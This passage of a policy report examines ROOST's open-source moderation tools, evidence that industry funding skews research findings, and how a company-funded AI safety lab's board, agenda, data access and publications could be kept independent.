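Each platform that runs a ROOST tool must supply its own rules. ROOST does not publish a standard list of what platforms should remove, which avoids several disputes. Platformer observed that when ROOST launched, content moderation itself was under suspicion and legal threat in the United States. A shared rulebook written with money from Google and OpenAI would have looked like an attempt by large companies to decide what people could say on their competitors' sites. It would also have suited platforms poorly, since a newsroom's comment section and a dating app face different problems.

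The separation also makes it safer to publish the code. A spammer who reads Osprey's source code can learn how the program processes rules, but not which rules Bluesky has written or what triggers them, because each platform keeps its rules private.

However, a platform can install the tools and still write weak rules. Osprey applies whatever rules the platform gives it, lenient or strict, and a model that applies a written policy misses whatever the policy leaves out. Khan notes that each platform must develop and maintain its own rules, which is hardest for the small organisations ROOST most wants to help.

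The arrangement also doesn't affect a company's basic product decisions. A company could run all of ROOST's tools without ever asking whether teenagers should have open-ended conversations with artificial companions at all, which was Character.AI's hardest question. Founding ROOST also doesn't show that a company's own product is safe. At the launch, Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* noted that Bloomberg Businessweek had reported in 2024 on a "pedophile problem" at Roblox, which then changed its policies and restricted children's private messages.

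### Who directs ROOST, and who stayed out

ROOST's president, Camille François, described it in *Launching ROOST* as "not a corporate membership organization", but two of the ten directors listed in *Meet Our Team* work for founding companies. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, is co-chair, and Vincent Courson leads child safety work at Google. The other co-chair, Eli Sugarman, works for the Hewlett Foundation, a philanthropy that is not a founding partner.

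François is a director as well. The remaining seats belong to:

- Angela Lungati, head of the non-profit technology organisation Ushahidi
- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister
- Jamil Jaffer, an investor at Paladin Capital
- Mark Surman, president of Mozilla
- Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer and former Google vice-president
- Niki Christoff, a communications strategist

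Some of these directors have looser ties to the sponsors or the industry. Mozilla gave a small seed grant for the Columbia University research that became ROOST, according to Mozilla's *ROOST*. Jaffer invests in trust and safety, the industry's name for work against abuse on platforms. Employees of the founding companies could not outvote the rest of the board, but a sponsor can still have influence if the organisation needs that sponsor's next donation.

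Sponsors have a larger share of the technical committee. Three of its eight members work for Roblox, OpenAI and Discord, and the Roblox engineer is a co-chair. Members serve 18-month terms, according to Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*. The three sponsor employees have useful experience, since they run safety systems at a scale few others have seen. Their presence also means that people whose employers supply tools to ROOST help decide which tools it develops.

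Meta, Reddit and Snap were not partners at launch. In October 2026, ROOST's home page listed Microsoft, Match Group, Zoom and GitHub among its partners, but still not those three, nor Character.AI. Meta contributes indirectly, because Coop uses Meta's open-source program for matching image fingerprints, and ROOST hosts support sessions for it. Companies can download the code without becoming partners, so the list may leave out some companies that use the tools.

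Khan argued that the absence of large platforms such as Meta and Snap could prevent ROOST from setting standards for the whole industry. Their absence probably matters less for the supply of tools, because Meta and Snap can afford to build their own and a company like Kyodo benefits from Coop whether or not Meta joins. The main losses are the work their engineers might have contributed and an easier exchange of information between platforms about the same abusers.

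### Code released, code in use and harm prevented

ROOST has clearly released working software, and several named organisations use it. The evidence that the software has reduced harm is much thinner.

| Tool | Code released | Known users | Closest figure to an effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Version 1.0 in January 2026, 1.1.0 later | Bluesky, Discord, Matrix | More than 100,000 enforcement actions a day at Bluesky |
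| Coop | Version 1.0 in June 2026 | Kyodo, Notion and others that ROOST does not name | 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks at Kyodo |
| Shared models | gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, PolicyLM in October 2026 | OpenAI, for gpt-oss-safeguard | No comparable figure |

Anyone can run the code without telling ROOST, so any count of known users is a minimum. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for governments and funders, added Coop to its list after checking things such as licensing, ownership, documentation and privacy. The listing should make Coop easier for public bodies to adopt, but it does not measure how much abuse Coop catches.

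Bluesky is the most detailed example of the code in use. Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day on Bluesky, and roughly one in 450 leads to an enforcement action. Chang reports that Bluesky's staff now write 22 rules a month, up from 13, and that the company saves an estimated $70,000 a year on data storage. These figures are good evidence that Osprey works at scale and costs less to run. They do not measure how many of the enforcement actions were correct or how much spam users see, which may not have fallen if spammers who lose an account open another.

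ROOST also reports that one unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users cut its safety team's costs by about 95 per cent after moving to a self-hosted copy of Coop. The organisation could spend the savings on more reviewers or keep the money.

Kyodo's 19 reports come closer to showing an effect on children. ROOST writes that the threats in these reports would otherwise have gone undetected, and Kyodo's chief executive credits Coop with taking child safety to "a whole other level". But Kyodo had been filing reports by hand before it adopted Coop, and ROOST gives no figure for that period, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 19 Kyodo would have found anyway. A report also only begins an investigation, and more than 8 per cent of those that technology companies sent to NCMEC in 2024 contained too little information to show where the offence had happened or which police force should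 receive the case. ROOST designed Coop's reporting form with NCMEC to reduce this problem, and arranged a working session between NCMEC and Kyodo.

ROOST warns against reading report totals as a measure of abuse, because better tools may increase the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

The same post announced that Coop now connects to a new OpenAI classifier that detects previously uncatalogued abuse images. Users had repeatedly asked ROOST for an openly licensed classifier that could do this. OpenAI's is free, but organisations must apply to OpenAI for approval. According to OpenAI's published documentation, it performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and it has not been tested on video. ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of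 these detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety specialist who also sits on its technical committee. That research could show how often the tools miss abuse or flag innocent images, but finding out whether fewer children come to harm on the platforms that use them would require a different kind of study.

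## Does company money change what research finds?

Company-funded studies favour the company's product more often than other studies do. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials by source of funding. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported much more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them, although the experiment made other changes at the same time. Research on technology companies has mostly counted scientists' ties to industry, which is weaker evidence that money changes findings.

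### How a sponsor can shape research without falsifying it

A sponsor can influence research through the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review article, describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects that the food industry sponsored. According to the review, 40 per cent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Each exercise study may be sound, but someone who read them all would learn little about the sponsors' products.

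Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this tactic "industrial distraction". They give the example of tobacco companies that promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. A chatbot company could similarly pay for research on how parents supervise their children, but not on how attached teenagers become to its characters.

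The design of a study can also favour the sponsor. According to the same review, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded drug trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can show that a drug works without testing whether a competitor's drug works better.

Researchers can also choose which statistical threshold to apply. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted values below 0.1 when they reported benefits to users' well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015.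 They then made a standard correction for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and treated the effect as not significant. The result would have counted as an effect under the threshold Meta had used for benefits.

A company can also run many studies and publish only the ones it likes. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, so the ban may not have been the cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reported a measure that failed, though they think the company had probably tried other measures.

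The same problem could arise in a lab that builds safety features. If the lab tests 20 features that have no effect and counts a feature as a success when the p-value is below 0.05, on average one will appear to work by chance. If the lab publishes only that result, the paper can mislead readers even if everything in it is true.

Researchers frame their findings last, when they turn results into conclusions. The fictional Brightvale lab found that its sponsor's crisis alert missed a third of dangerous conversations. It could accurately report that the alert "detects most users at risk", and many readers would read no further.

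Researchers may also censor themselves for fear of losing their next grant. This is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that researchers chose not to write. In technology research, pressure over access to data is better documented. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. They argue that fear of losing access may also discourage researchers from publishing work based on data they collected by other means, but they do not measure how often this happens.

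A sponsor may be able to get favourable results without pressuring anyone, by funding scientists whose methods already tend to produce them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on drugs for irregular heartbeat, in which companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Some of those scientists became prominent in the field because of the funding. Editorial independence does not protect against this kind of selection, because the researchers are already free to publish what they believe.

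### What comparisons of sponsored and independent studies show

The largest body of evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The team found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

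Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 per cent would have favourable conclusions. The difference is large enough to matter to a doctor choosing a drug, but many sponsored studies are still unfavourable to the sponsor.

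| Outcome in sponsored studies, relative to others | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not stated in the summary |

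A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so it is unclear from the review whether sponsorship affects what studies report about side effects. The last row is direct evidence of framing, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. However, it is based on only six papers.

Differences in trial quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the bias comes from something standard quality checks do not detect. A single sponsored study therefore warrants some caution even if a reader finds no flaws in it.

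Lisa Bero, the senior author, said the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review's quality grades are lower than that phrase implies, and its literature search ended in 2015.

Research on tobacco found a far larger difference. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. A British Medical Journal news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded them.

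The figure of 88 is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which people often mistake for a ratio of probabilities. One group can be 88 times as likely as another to reach a conclusion only if the other reaches it about 1 per cent of the time or less, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. But with an odds ratio of 88, if 10 per cent of authors without tobacco ties had found passive smoking harmless, about 91 per cent of those with ties would have done so. That is about nine times the share, still a large difference.

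People writing a review article have more freedom than people running a trial, which may partly explain why the gap was so wide. They decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each one, and very few of the 106 articles followed a systematic method. Two people could therefore read much the same research and reach opposite conclusions.

Studies of drinks show a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. In 35 of them, researchers gave people a drink or otherwise intervened. Industry alone paid for 16 of these studies, none of which was unfavourable. Seven of the other 19 were unfavourable. If funding were unrelated to the outcome, all seven would fall among those 19 by chance only about once in 130 times.

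### Why an association does not show that money is the cause

These comparisons share a weakness, because companies do not choose at random what to fund. A drug company funds large trials of the drugs that looked best in earlier tests, so its trials may be favourable because its drugs are good. Companies may also choose researchers who already agree with them. Tobacco companies, for example, might have funded some authors because they already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. In both cases, company funding would be associated with favourable findings even if the money never changed a researcher's mind.

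If money changes researchers' judgement, guaranteed funding and a right to publish should help. If the sponsor is instead choosing researchers likely to agree with it, someone else has to choose the researchers.

Oostrom (2024), *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addresses the first alternative explanation by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were identical, the quality of the sponsor's drug cannot explain the difference.

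In one example from this research, reported by ScienceBlog, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much about this pair of drugs, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many pairs. Oostrom also found that differences in the trials' length, dosage, size and type of patient explained little of the gap.

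Selective publication explained most of the effect, because the public is less likely to see the results when a manufacturer's trial goes badly. Oostrom told Drug Discovery News that she lacked reliable information on side effects and could not rule out that someone had manipulated results. The paper suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a study before they run it, may reduce the bias. Registration lets outsiders notice when a study never reports its results.

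This finding can hold even when researchers are honest and trials are well run. A doctor who read every published Wyeth trial would overestimate the drug even if each trial were accurate.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment on pollution audits provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, because plants were randomly assigned to different audit systems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the regulator.

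As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 of them came under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

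- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

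Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants were emitting.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the legal limit. For airborne particles from boilers, they put 93 per cent of plants within the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

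Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Readings still clustered just below the limit more than they should have, which shows that some false reporting continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

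Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few old-system plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the estimated reduction. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrank it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers thought the high readings were genuine.

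The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Plants in the new system got all the changes together, so random assignment, higher fees, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses could each have contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to work poorly alone. For example, if a central pool had paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors work.

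The bonuses may have had an effect of their own. When they began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old one. But all the new-system auditors became eligible at the same time, so anything else that changed for them then could have contributed to the jump.

The source of the central pool also limits the comparison with company-founded labs. The researchers running the Gujarat experiment raised the money, so the plants under the new system paid nothing toward their auditors' fees. The experiment therefore did not test a pool funded by the industry being audited. If AI companies paid into such a pool, safety researchers would not depend on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

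### Two research bodies with industry money

Two American research bodies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Health Effects Institute, show how differently industry-funded research can turn out. Both took money from industries whose products were suspected of causing disease.

US cigarette companies set up the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, originally as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice. They promised the public that it would support research into tobacco and health. Outside scientists awarded its ordinary grants, and many recipients did respectable research on the biology of disease. But company lawyers helped choose separate "special projects" that could be useful in lawsuits and public debate. The companies cited the council's work as a sign that the dangers of smoking were still an open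 question. The council closed under the 1998 settlement between cigarette companies and US states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it in a long-running scheme to deceive the public.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) began work in 1980. HigherGov, which publishes US government grant records, describes it as a partnership that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the American car industry set up to study the health effects of vehicle emissions and other air pollution. The *2025 HEI Annual Report* (2025) describes the institute's science as independent and impartial, but most industry-funded bodies describe themselves that way, as the tobacco council did, so the institute's structure and record are better evidence.

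| Design feature | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle makers, in roughly equal shares |
| Choice of projects | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, with company lawyers involved in special projects | A research committee of outside scientists |
| Assessment of results | No separate committee to review finished studies | A review committee that takes no part in choosing studies |
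| Publication | Mostly left to individual researchers | The institute publishes studies together with its reviewers' comments |

Two studies linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, and industry groups challenged them when the EPA used them to justify stricter limits. The institute commissioned an independent team to re-analyse the original data. In 2000 it published the team's results, which largely confirmed the link and were unwelcome to much of industry.

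The most important difference may be that the institute's two main funders had opposing interests. The EPA had reason to object if the institute understated the harm from exhaust fumes, and carmakers had reason to object if it overstated the harm. Nobody who paid for the tobacco council stood to gain from evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Some later bodies also lacked a funder who stood to gain from evidence of harm, such as the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which was first funded by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, and GambleAware, a British charity that long relied on donations from gambling companies.

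However, two cases cannot show which design feature made the difference. The industries also had different incentives. Carmakers already faced emission limits and could benefit from research the regulator would accept, whereas cigarette companies benefited from delay. The institute's structure might have worked less well if its industry sponsors had wanted only to prolong the debate.

Character.AI's announcement named one source of money for its lab, so the lab as announced is closer to the tobacco council in this respect. ROOST is backed by several companies and philanthropies, which gives it some protection from funder influence. But its corporate funders share an interest in avoiding costly duties for platforms, and none of its announced founders is a regulator.

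### Company ties in social media and AI research

Technology companies have close ties to the scientists who study their products. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journals' rules required disclosure. Only 20 per cent of the papers disclosed any tie to industry. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

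This is good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of influence, because the study uses a broad definition of a tie. A paper about X counts if one of its authors recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. By a strict standard, some of the study's researchers also have ties, which they disclose. For example, Google and Meta covered conference accommodation for two of them, and their research centre has received money from Microsoft.

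The paper also estimates that about 80 per cent of the research had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less certain. Journals rarely name reviewers, so the researchers applied the rate of ties among 82 named reviewers to the anonymous ones. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who do not. On the other hand, the public records used for the estimate miss many ties, including consulting work and shares in the companies.

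The topics of the papers are more relevant to a safety lab. Papers on how users share misinformation had more industry ties than expected, and papers on how platforms themselves work had fewer. This fits the idea that companies direct attention towards users' behaviour and away from product design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that industry ties caused this pattern. Companies may have changed what researchers study or supported people who already preferred those topics. The study did not test whether papers with ties reached findings more favourable to companies.

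Studies of AI research have mostly measured how common company involvement is, and the results depend on how involvement is defined. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found at least one author from industry on 28 per cent of them. By 2024 the share was more than a third. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted only papers that acknowledged company funding, which made up 10 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 12 per cent were highly cited, compared with 2 per cent of papers with no declared funding. Neither study measures bias, and a paper may attract citations because company money paid for better equipment or because the work was good.

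*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing which harms companies study. It classified generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems of AI products, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. The paper found six company papers on behavioural risks, but none on addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, which were central issues in the lawsuits against Character.AI.

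The universities did only slightly better, at 6 per cent, and the study found no university papers on addiction or relationships either, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Universities may have lacked data on how people use chatbots, which the companies hold, or may have been slow to take up a new subject. The study may also have missed some work, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", but not for "companion" or "relationship". The study also covers companies' own research, so it cannot show what a separate lab with company funding would choose to study.

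Researchers in the field disagree about how to treat company research. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and ethics, one participant found it "very problematic" that people assume AI companies must be right because they employ the best scientists. Another thought AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against work from traditional universities. The study also stresses that companies have talented researchers and data on how large numbers of people use AI. Rejecting all company research would therefore exclude some of the best-informed work, including findings that outsiders cannot produce.

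### What carries over to a lab that builds features

The figures from medicine and pollution do not apply directly to chatbots. Nobody has compared enough company-funded and independent tests of chatbot safety features to say whether sponsorship makes a favourable result 1.27 times as likely, or whether the effect is larger or smaller.

The medical evidence applies most closely when a lab tests its own features. Like a drug company, the lab has an interest in showing that its product works, and so does its sponsor. The lab can choose an easy comparison, such as testing a crisis alert against no alert rather than against a competitor's alert that might do better. It can also choose not to publish results for features that failed. Oostrom's results suggest that this could distort the published evidence even if the lab tested every feature carefully.

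If the lab releases a classifier, other people can run it on their own test conversations and calculate how often it fails, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. This takes far less time and money than repeating a drug trial. But outside tests may not show how well a crisis alert works on a real platform, where results depend on the company's settings, its users and the staff who review cases. To test that, an outsider would need access to the company's systems, which the sponsor can refuse.

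The fall in pollution in Gujarat also depended on legal limits and enforcement, which a company-founded lab may lack. Auditors measured emissions against the limits, and the regulator punished plants that exceeded them by a wide margin. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. A lab might report accurately that its sponsor's alert misses a third of users in distress, but if no rule limits how many it may miss, the sponsor can accept the finding and change nothing.

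Outside tests do even less to limit a company's influence over which questions get studied, because testers can check only the features that a lab releases. The studies of food, social media and AI research are all consistent with the idea that companies prefer research that leaves the basic product unchanged, though none proves it. A company that founds a lab to build safety features has already made part of this choice by assuming that better features are the solution. That assumption may be wrong for open-ended chat with teenagers, as Character.AI's own announcement suggested.

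## Who should control the lab's board, research agenda, data and publications?

People who do not depend on the sponsor should choose the lab's directors and projects and decide what it publishes. A contract should require the sponsor to give the lab access to data and models. The sponsor can reasonably keep a few narrow rights, such as removing users' personal details from a paper. Character.AI published no such terms for its lab, so the most detailed evidence comes from charities, academics and evaluators that work with larger technology companies.

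### Who appoints and removes the board?

A non-profit's charter and bylaws determine who can appoint and remove its directors. The invented company Brightvale filled its lab's board with its own executives. A sponsor could appoint outsiders instead and still control them if it could dismiss them at will, because directors would know that they might lose their seats over an unwelcome vote. A stronger arrangement gives directors fixed terms and lets only their fellow directors remove them, for reasons such as misconduct. The sponsor holds a minority of seats or none, and it cannot rewrite the bylaws to remove these protections.

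A sponsor that appoints a minority of the directors can still have a veto. Suppose it appoints three of seven. The other four can outvote them on ordinary decisions, but if the bylaws require two-thirds of the directors to approve the budget, five must vote in favour, so the sponsor's three can block it.

A sponsor can ask an outside body to choose the lab's first directors. Facebook (now Meta) similarly relied on outsiders when it recruited academics to study its effects on the 2020 US election. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Tech Policy Press reported that the two then selected 15 colleagues. This kept the company out of most of the individual choices. But the project's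 outside observer later noted that one could argue Meta had vetted the group in advance, since its members already had connections to Social Science One.

An independent board has drawbacks for the sponsor and the public. Outside directors know less about the product, and a company may give less money to a lab it cannot control. Directors who choose their own successors may also become accountable to no one, so fixed term limits are worth having.

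The Youth AI Safety Institute avoids some of these problems because its industry funders did not found it. Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest contributed money, but the institute operates under Common Sense Media, which had worked on children and technology for 23 years. The institute acknowledges the remaining conflict on its website: "Some of our funders make AI products that we test." Common Sense Media also lists philanthropic funders there, including the Hewlett Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation.

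The institute's conflict-of-interest rule bars only current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from the board of advisers, so someone who recently left Anthropic could join. The launch statement does not define a partner. One adviser, Mehran Sahami, is a Stanford engineering professor, and the institute works with a laboratory at Stanford's medical school. It is unclear whether the rule treats the whole university as a partner or only that laboratory.

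More importantly, the rule applies to people who give advice, and the launch statement describes no equivalent rule for Common Sense Media's directors or for the staff who write the ratings. The statement claims "complete editorial independence over published results", but doesn't say how much each funder gave or for how long, whether funders can see a rating before publication, or whether they can stop paying after a bad one.

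Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT and Claude before the institute opened, but that does not show how the institute will treat a funder whose next grant it wants. In its rating of Character.AI, the institute describes "unacceptable risks" to children and recommends that nobody under 18 use the app. Some testers found that the protections for teenagers disappeared in voice mode. But Character.AI is not a listed funder, so criticising it did not put any of the institute's funding at risk.

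The same rating suggests that a teenager who wants a non-judgmental listener may be safer with a standard AI assistant than with a companion app. That conclusion favours the kind of product Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but it may also be correct. A fairer test of the institute's independence would compare its ratings of funders' products with its ratings of other companies' products that do the same job, using tests that outsiders can repeat.

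### Who chooses the projects?

A sponsor with no seats on the board can still control the lab by approving or rejecting each project. The lab is more independent if its research director chooses the projects with advice from outside scientists, and the sponsor can only make suggestions. The 2020 election studies show that a company can influence the research agenda even after it promises not to.

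Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions. The researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. They also refused to take the company's money. Tucker told the Bloomberg journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence".

Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and report publicly on it. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and governing documents. He published his conclusions in *Science* and discussed them with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for future collaborations.

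He meant that the academics made their own decisions, but only within limits Meta set. They had the final say over research design, interpretation and the framing of the papers. However, Meta could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds, and it decided which changes to its platforms they could test. The academics could ask people to deactivate their accounts or show them posts in chronological order. Some also wanted to invent new features that might reduce political polarisation, but Meta did not allow it.

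That restriction would damage a safety lab more than it damaged the election project. The academics could still learn a good deal by varying existing features, but a lab meant to invent safety features would lose most of its purpose if the sponsor could rule out new ones.

The order of the work also mattered. The project planned 17 papers. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and the academics agreed. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, almost three years after the election, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner thought there could be an innocent explanation, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into leading journals. But Meta benefited from having those results appear first, even if its researchers did not intend that.

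A lab can reduce this influence by deciding the order of its own projects and publishing a list of them when they begin. It could also publish the sponsor's suggestions, so that readers can see whether the sponsor keeps steering it towards the same subjects. Some of those suggestions will be useful, because a company's engineers know which problems users run into and what they could realistically install. A lab that ignored the suggestions might produce good research that no product team used.

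Company funding can narrow research to subjects that would not require changes to the basic product, so the agreement could also reserve part of the budget for questions about product design. In a lab with ten researchers, reserving one-fifth of the budget would pay for two people to study, for example, whether long conversations make teenagers more dependent on a chatbot. The sponsor could not prevent these studies from starting, though it could still ignore their findings.

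### Who grants access to data, models and the working product?

In the weakest arrangement, the sponsor considers each request for data separately and can refuse without giving a reason. The lab may then have too little data to find much, even if it is free to publish all its findings.

According to Wagner, the election researchers could not hold or analyse Meta's raw data about individual users. Meta's staff ran the analyses, while the researchers checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. This was partly because the researchers refused to become temporary Meta employees, which would have given them access to the raw data but created a financial tie. Wagner's account is hard to reconcile with the Annenberg School's description of their access as "no-strings-attached".

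The academics also had trouble finding out what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. A safety lab therefore needs a list of the data its sponsor holds and a right to ask for it.

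Anthropic has gone further with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026, it announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report on the terms, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

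The agreement excludes a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic reasons that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that leaked architectural details would be damaging, though they rarely matter to a risk assessment. When they do matter, Anthropic can share them with explicit internal approval.

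Excluding customer data would limit a lab that studies companion chatbots much more than it limits METR, which mainly needs to know how Anthropic's models behave and how the company controls them. A lab that tests crisis alerts needs the conversations themselves, or at least a way to run its tests on them, so Anthropic's terms would leave it without its most important evidence.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, which makes it easier to plan the work and limit what each assessor sees. But an assessor who notices a problem outside the scope may have no right to investigate it.

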